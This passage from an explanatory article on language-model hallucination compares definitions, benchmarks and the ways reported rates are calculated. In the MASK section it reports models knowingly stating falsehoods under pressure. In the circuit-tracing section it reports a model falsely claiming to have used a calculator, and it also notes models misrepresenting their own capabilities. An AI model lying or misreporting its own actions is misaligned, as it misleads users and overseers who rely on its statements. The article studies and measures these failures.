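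We should expect some difference, because a confabulation is by definition a question that the model has failed under every condition tried. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording. This shows that the result isn't true by definition, but confabulations may still be the hardest questions, and any method might do worse on them.

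They tested seven detection methods that use uncertainty to give each response a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. After they added the invitation to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained, though this varied widely by method. Methods that measured uncertainty from the model's internal states detected confabulations better than those that relied on its wording.

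Kim and colleagues count the high scores for expressed uncertainty as failures, because in their scheme these responses are not hallucinations. This is less convincing, because the detectors worked from the original question alone, and most of the errors labelled as expressed uncertainty after the invitation had been confabulations before it. A user would want a detector to flag those confident, wrong answers.

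Whichever label applies, they advise developers to try rewording the question before adding documents for the model to consult, because rewording takes little effort and is often sufficient. About 15% of the 91 papers concluded that outside knowledge was necessary, and most of those had never tried it.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had already given "confabulation" a different technical meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick words. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical.

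Their detector measures this variation. It samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. The detector then calculates the *semantic entropy*, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where in the simplest version *p* is each group's share of the answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five are G12C and five are G12D, it is about 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.3.

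Semantic entropy scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. But if a model gives the same answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, whether that answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They think consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data, have a different cause, and do not call them confabulations.

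Kim and colleagues' typical case of confabulation is a model that keeps answering wrongly however the tester asks. The two definitions agree only when a model keeps changing its answer and never gets it right.

| Answers when the tester asks repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Various wrong answers, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
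| Wrong at first, sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. The older meaning is also still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts. A claim that a method detects confabulations is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of the term, because a tool built to detect one kind may miss the other.

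### When is a false answer a lie?

Farquhar and colleagues also exclude cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Lying in the usual sense requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, though people who catch a chatbot inventing a source often say that it lied.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turn this into a test. They define lying as making a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B*, with the intent that someone accept *S* as true. They define inaccuracy separately, as a difference between *B* and the truth. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it is therefore inaccurate but honest. A model can also lie by saying something true. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, and a model that believed it was 9% but said 11.4% to please a client would be lying.

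The hard part is finding out what a model believes. Ren and colleagues ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, they record no belief, and nothing the model says on the subject counts as a lie. Before asking any of these questions, they give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and situations that encourage the model to stand by an earlier falsehood.

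The benchmark has about 1,500 such cases. Among the models with listed scores, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). More knowledge reduces errors caused by ignorance, but there is no reason it should stop a model from saying what it does not believe.

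Intent is the weak point of the test. Ren and colleagues rely on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, and don't check for intent separately. Without the pressure, a lie in their test would resemble a semantic illusion, because in both the model gives a wrong answer to one prompt and the right answer to another. Requiring a stable belief helps to separate the two. A model that gets a fact right on only 13% or 17% of attempts would seldom give three matching correct answers. The test would usually record it as having no belief, or as having a false one if its wrong answers agreed, so repeating its usual wrong answer would not count as a lie. As further support, when the team asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its replies matched their labels in 84% of cases.

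The distinction matters for remedies too. Yona and colleagues cite experiments by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally.

### When a name seems familiar

Behavioural tests infer what a model knows from its output. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They searched for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others. Their technical account is in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's online research series, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains the work for general readers.

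The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "basketball". Nothing suppresses the group for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, so the model responds with an apology. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

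The same thing can apparently happen without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Probably the model recognised the name and this suppressed its default response of declining, even though it could not name a paper correctly. Once it had begun to answer, it produced a plausible guess.

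On this account the error is not a lie. The researchers found a faulty signal about whether the model knew enough to answer, but no correct title that it was holding back. In a harder case from the same research, the model was asked for the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of any calculation. They call this bullshitting, in the philosophical sense of answering without regard for the truth. Calling it a lie would also require showing that the model internally represented the fact that it had no calculator.

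The researchers acknowledge in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the explanation is incomplete. They had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to change the model's behaviour, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The detailed work also covers only a handful of prompts and one model, which newer models have replaced.

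Later studies support parts of the account but complicate it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that manipulating a model's internal activity can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. It also warns that a system that abstains when a name seems unfamiliar will more often decline questions about little-known people and things, whether or not the model could have answered them. But fame doesn't always mislead models. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One GPT model's error rate was 8% in those cases and 14% in the rest.

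Not every model declines by default, either. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on people's names and found that some often replied that they did not know a name, while the others wrote a confident biography every time.

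## How does the definition change the reported rate?

A hallucination rate is the number of outputs counted as hallucinations divided by a total. The count depends on the reference used to check the outputs and on how hedged errors are treated. The total may be all the questions in a test, only the questions the model attempted, or the individual claims in its answers. Published rates often omit which total was used. A model that replies "I don't know" to an unfamiliar name makes fewer false statements than one that writes a biography, but how much lower its rate is depends on these choices.

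### Three rates from one set of answers

In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two models, with every question counted as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. The shares were 22%, 26% and 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for the older o4-mini. OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions to get its "rate of hallucination", but two other denominators are just as reasonable.

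| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26 ÷ 100 = 26% | 75 ÷ 100 = 75% |
| Questions the model attempted | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |

A company that wants to know how many of its employees' questions will end in a false answer needs wrong answers as a share of all questions. An employee who already has an answer on the screen needs wrong answers as a share of attempted questions. The newer model is much less impressive on that measure, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

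It is also debatable which answers belong in the numerator. OpenAI's post says a model hallucinates when it "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but its error rate includes every wrong answer. A hedged guess presumably counts as an error, since the table defines an abstention as giving no specific answer. Yona and colleagues prefer to count only confident errors. That rule could lower both models' rates, but the size of any drop can't be calculated from the published figures.

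Both the models and the test are dated. OpenAI noted in the same post that some models already scored close to 100% on simple tests like SimpleQA, which leaves few errors to count.

### A rate that leaves out the right answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. The models work without search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

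A grading model then sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are:

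- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate therefore has the same kind of denominator as the last row of the SimpleQA table. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it. OpenAI's researchers want ordinary benchmarks to adopt this kind of penalty.

A model that knows a lot can have a high hallucination rate, because the calculation excludes its correct answers. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, about a third of GPT-5's.

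Other denominators narrow the gap or remove it. GPT-5 was wrong on 81% of the 61% of questions it did not get right, or about 49% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 22% for Haiku. Among the answers each model gave, excluding partially correct ones, about 56% of GPT-5's and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku abstained far more often, which is an advantage, but when either model did answer, it was about equally likely to be wrong.

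A hallucination rate is easy to misread when its denominator is misstated. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. Another article from the same publisher, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, correctly divides by only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of that 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

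Gemini 3 Pro also had the best net score on the same test, 13 compared with 4.8 for the next model, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It led Google DeepMind's (2025) FACTS benchmarks as well, with an overall score of 68.8%. A buyer who looked only at those rankings would have picked it as the most factual model without learning that it nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer.

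A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions.

### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and launched a new version of the test with 3,000 questions. Most models' net scores fell as a result, so scores from the old and new versions can't be compared. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Those wrong answers are roughly 13% of its right and wrong answers combined, but roughly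 57% of the questions it failed to get right.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Its name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can't hold much specialist knowledge, so its low rate mostly means that it seldom guesses. Fable 5.2 holds far more knowledge but has a much higher hallucination rate.

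Which ranking to use depends on the task. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit a system with search tools, because it can identify which questions to look up. A model that answers more questions correctly is more useful to someone who can't look things up.

The rate can also rise when little has changed for users. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, because the newer model attempted more questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24%, and the additional right answers offset the additional wrong ones in the overall score.

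When Artificial Analysis ranks models overall, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Someone choosing a model for a medical helpline might want to reverse those weights.

### Rates for summaries

Rates are usually much lower when a model is given a document to work from. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by researchers at Vectara and several universities, explains that an automatic detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks the summaries. Each summary is judged against its article, so the leaderboard measures faithfulness.

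The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports one of the best scores from the leaderboard's earlier version. That 0.7% is not comparable with the 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two rates don't show that Google's models got worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash only had to stick to a text it was given, while Gemini 3 Pro had to recall obscure facts unaided, and its rate was calculated without the questions it answered correctly.

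Vectara has since replaced the articles with harder ones, intended to challenge models as strong as GPT-5. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, from 50 to 24,000 words long, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*, which gives May 2026 as the latest update. A model's score could therefore rise between the two versions even if the model didn't change. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

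The leaderboard also lists how often each model answered and how long its summaries were. Both figures help readers interpret the hallucination rate. A model that writes one cautious sentence about a 24,000-word report has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that writes a page, but its summary may be useless.

Summaries and questions test different things, so a developer can report the results separately. According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic did this for its model Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations.

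### Wrong claims and wrong responses

A long answer may contain a dozen claims, and one of them may be false. A tester can report either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain a wrong claim. OpenAI reported both for GPT-5 and some older models, using real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. For the second measure, it counted only responses with at least one major error.

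| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Which model did worst depends on the measure. GPT-4o had the highest share of wrong claims, by a small margin, but o3 had more responses with a major error. This may be because o3's responses were longer. The figures imply that o3 made nearly nine claims per response and GPT-4o nearly eight, so o3 had more opportunities to make a major error.

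The word "major" also makes a large difference. If each of o3's claims had an independent 12.7% chance of being wrong, about 70% of its responses would have contained at least one error. The reported figure for major errors is 22%. Some of the gap may arise because errors cluster in the same responses, but much of it probably comes from leaving out minor errors, and deciding which errors are minor takes judgment.

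Later figures for what appears to be the same model differ considerably. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports results from the GPT-5.2 system card in which GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of its responses. The rate per claim was about three quarters lower than before, while the rate per response was about half again as high. OpenAI based the later test on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real conversations. Most likely the prompts or the grading had changed, so neither pair of numbers is a fixed property of the model.

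Tests on real traffic are useful because they weight questions by how often people ask them. They also give low rates, because most users rarely ask hard questions, such as what the heating value of coal coke is. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for the few who do.

When rates are this low, mistakes by the grader start to matter. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on facts about Monperrus's own life, so Monperrus could spot every error. The best AI judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of hallucinations it finds, and 1 is perfect.) That is a good score, but a judge that wrongly flagged one in every hundred correct claims would add about a percentage point to a model's rate, which is more than GPT-5.2's entire reported rate for claims (0.8%).

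### What does 4.2% measure?

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that it scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is close to the 4% that the two Gemini 4 models achieved on AA-Omniscience, but the tests are different, and the announcement doesn't explain what the 4.2% is a percentage of.

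The benchmark may measure how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities. OpenAI lists the result under alignment, among tests of whether the model stays within the limits it was given. OpenAI also says in the announcement that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio between the two scores (12.2 is about 2.9 times 4.2). If this is the same test, the benchmark counts errors like claiming to have used a calculator that isn't there, and a low score is no evidence that Astra gets birthdays or citations right.

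Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that the reported hallucination rates changed twice. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early afternoon of 3 September, 2% by 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact model version and how the test is run, and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates.

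Noise of that size would be large compared with a rate of 4.2%, and outsiders can't estimate it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. With 500 independent items, a measured rate of 4.2% would fit a true rate from about 2.4% to 6%. With 10,000, the range would be about 3.8% to 4.6%. Astra's lead over Sol is probably too large to be noise in either case, but the difference between 4.2% and 2% might not be.

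### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Lawyers care about these numbers because an invented case can end up in a court filing. Companies that sell legal research tools responded with systems that retrieve real documents before answering. In their 2023 advertising, Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters spoke of avoiding them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, later reached a settlement with Texas over its accuracy claims.

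In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and their colleagues (2024) tested the legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the questions or the scoring after seeing the results. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source that did not support what it said. The tools each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose chatbot they used for comparison.

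The definition explains part of the gap between the advertising and the results. LexisNexis's promise was about citations. If it meant only that every cited case exists, a tool could meet that promise and still hallucinate by Magesh and Surani's standard, for instance by citing a real judgment for a rule that the judgment rejects. A lawyer is unlikely to read "hallucination-free" so narrowly. A misgrounded citation may also be more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the point.

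Those results describe products from 2024, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since. Later tests have mostly measured something else. Artificial Analysis now runs a benchmark built with Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models draft documents for 120 legal tasks. Three AI judges grade the work, and a task earns no credit if it contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. The benchmark tests general models on drafting, so it doesn't show whether the research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters now live up to the claims of 2023. But failing a document for one serious false statement is closer to how a court would judge it than averaging over claims is.

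### What to ask of a percentage

Aigazine's headline figure for GPT-5.2 is a 40% cut in hallucinations, but the size of the cut depends on what is counted. In OpenAI's figures, the share of wrong claims fell from 1.5% with GPT-5.1 to 0.8% with GPT-5.2, a cut of about 47%, while the share of responses with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, or about 34%.

The reported reduction also depends on which older model the new one is compared with. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the new model's reductions are smaller when measured against GPT-5, at about 27% and 21%.

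The reported rate also depends on the reference and the grader. Here, an AI model with web access graded the answers, so which ones counted as wrong depended on what it found and how it interpreted it. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing how many items the test contained and how often the tested model declined to answer, because errors may fall when a model is more cautious rather than more knowledgeable.

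Finally, a reported rate is more useful when the test resembles the intended use. For summarising a contract, the relevant measure is a faithfulness score on long documents. For answering questions about obscure facts without a search tool, the share of attempted answers that were wrong is more informative. If a developer doesn't publish that share, readers can calculate it from the accuracy and abstention rates.

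## Can hallucination be eliminated?

A model that abstains from every question has a hallucination rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Some researchers count such a model as proof that hallucination is avoidable, while others consider only models that try to answer every question. This is a large part of why one paper can prove that hallucination is inevitable and another can deny it. The two sides mostly use different definitions, so they disagree about what would count as eliminating it.

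### A truth that disagrees with every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the most sweeping negative answer. It replaces the real world with a "formal world", in which a function *f* gives the one correct output for every possible input. The function must be computable, meaning that some program could work it out. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on at least one input. To avoid hallucinating, a model would have to match *f* on every possible string of text, and there are infinitely many of these.

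The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A simplified version needs only three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth (*f*) | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so A is wrong about question 1, B about question 2 and C about question 3. The full proof applies the same reversal to an infinite list that includes every model of a given class at every stage of its training. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained model is already on the list. Xu and colleagues then extend the argument to show that some *f* makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

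The theorem is sound but weaker than it seems. Xu and colleagues construct *f* from the models' answers so that it differs from them. The theorem doesn't show that the things people ask about, such as birthdays or case law, form such a function.

"Infinitely many" errors can also be very rare. Suppose that people ask the first question on the list half of the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth would then give a wrong answer about one time in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply to *Hallucination is Inevitable*.

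Xu and colleagues draw practical lessons about hard computations, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are 1,024 such strings of length 10, but more than 10<sup>30</sup> of length 100, so no existing model could finish the second list. They conclude that a model trained only on examples will hallucinate if people use it to solve problems of every kind, and that it should not make safety-critical decisions without outside aids. Their main theorem does not cover a model that gets extra information about *f* from a search engine or a calculator, as many chatbots now do. They also say that their analysis leaves out errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Most of the famous hallucinations are therefore excluded, since recalling a fact such as a birthday takes hardly any computation.

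The paper is not entirely consistent about abstention. Read literally, its definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because that answer differs from *f*, but the paper also accepts in its discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue from statistics instead of computability. They consider arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any rule. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They also assume ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no falsehoods and the world never changes.

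Their title uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe a model that produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text. Pretraining is meant to produce roughly this kind of model.

Suppose that half of the lunch posts in the training text report a lunch that no other post mentions. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about half of all future lunch posts will then report lunches absent from the training text. A calibrated model must match this rate, so about half of the lunches it writes about must also be absent from the training text. The model has no information about which of these new lunches really happened, and the possible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of its new lunches are therefore invented, and its hallucination rate for lunches is about 50%.

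More generally, Kalai and Vempala prove that the hallucination rate is very likely to be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. The bound gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It doesn't explain invented citations either, because most real publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. They also see no clear statistical reason why a summary must contain unsupported claims, since a program that can check the summary against the document can filter them out.

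*Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines truth only by the training distribution. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," that hallucination is inevitable. A developer can avoid it by giving up calibration. A model that only repeats facts from its training text never hallucinates in their sense, though it predicts new text poorly. Post-training also reduces both hallucination and calibration, but less drastically.

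### Writing a true statement and recognising one

OpenAI's September 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its argument rests on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from errors.

To make this precise, let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors from *E*. Any language model can take this quiz, by marking a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|. The paper proves that

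error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model writes statements above the threshold with how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining should make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions by a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

A model can get a quiz item wrong in two ways. If it marks an error as valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the quiz. If it marks valid statements as errors, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|. A calibrated model must still give the right total probability to the statements at or below 1/|*E*|, so whatever the valid ones don't receive goes to errors.

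If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing in the text favors any date, so a model that always answers gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error. It classifies the 364 wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the real one, which makes up half of the quiz, so its quiz error rate is 50%. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's true error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

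For birthdays in general, the paper arrives at the same rule as Kalai and Vempala. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least about 20% of all the birthday facts wrong.

Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task, and a better model can remove them. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out before answering, correctly counted one.

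### Why OpenAI says hallucination is not inevitable

None of this applies to a model that abstains when it doesn't know. OpenAI's paper says that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have only been pretrained. As a counterexample to the claim that all models must hallucinate, it describes a program that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. The program answers those questions and simple sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so by the inequality it must be badly calibrated in the special sense. By this definition, a model is free of hallucination if it never states a plausible falsehood, however few questions it answers.

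The calculator example also shows that the two sides barely contradict each other. Xu and colleagues' argument applies to any program that computes an answer for every input, including this one. But the "truth" that makes the program wrong might be one in which 3 + 8 is not 11.

Retellings can easily omit the restriction to base models. Xing, in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, writes that the paper shows hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable". Ha (2025), in *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, reports that they will never be completely eliminated. OpenAI's own post claims more narrowly that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find. A model can still abstain from answering those questions.

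### Making wrong answers cost more

If abstaining is possible, post-training should be able to teach it. According to OpenAI's paper, one reason it has not fully done so is that developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores, and the benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has AI graders rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an abstention would get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations would get a 5 or 6.

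The 2025 paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t* stated in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) from answering. This is negative when *p* is below 0.75, so abstaining gives a higher expected score in that range.

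| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even the birthday guess is worth making. Such penalties are an old idea, and exams such as the American SAT have used them. OpenAI's researchers go further by proposing to state the penalty in the question and apply it to mainstream benchmarks, instead of publishing another hallucination test that few developers will try to do well on.

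This would reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. At a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, a model should answer every question on which it is 80% confident, and if its confidence is accurate, a fifth of those answers will be wrong. A model that has learned a popular falsehood may also be 99% confident in it, and no scoring rule lets it detect the error.

### A test on four models

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*. It reports a test of the argument on models from four companies, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

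| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude's. But it lowered accuracy every time, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer.)

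Stating the rule also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1 and no check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But the models adjusted far too little to higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

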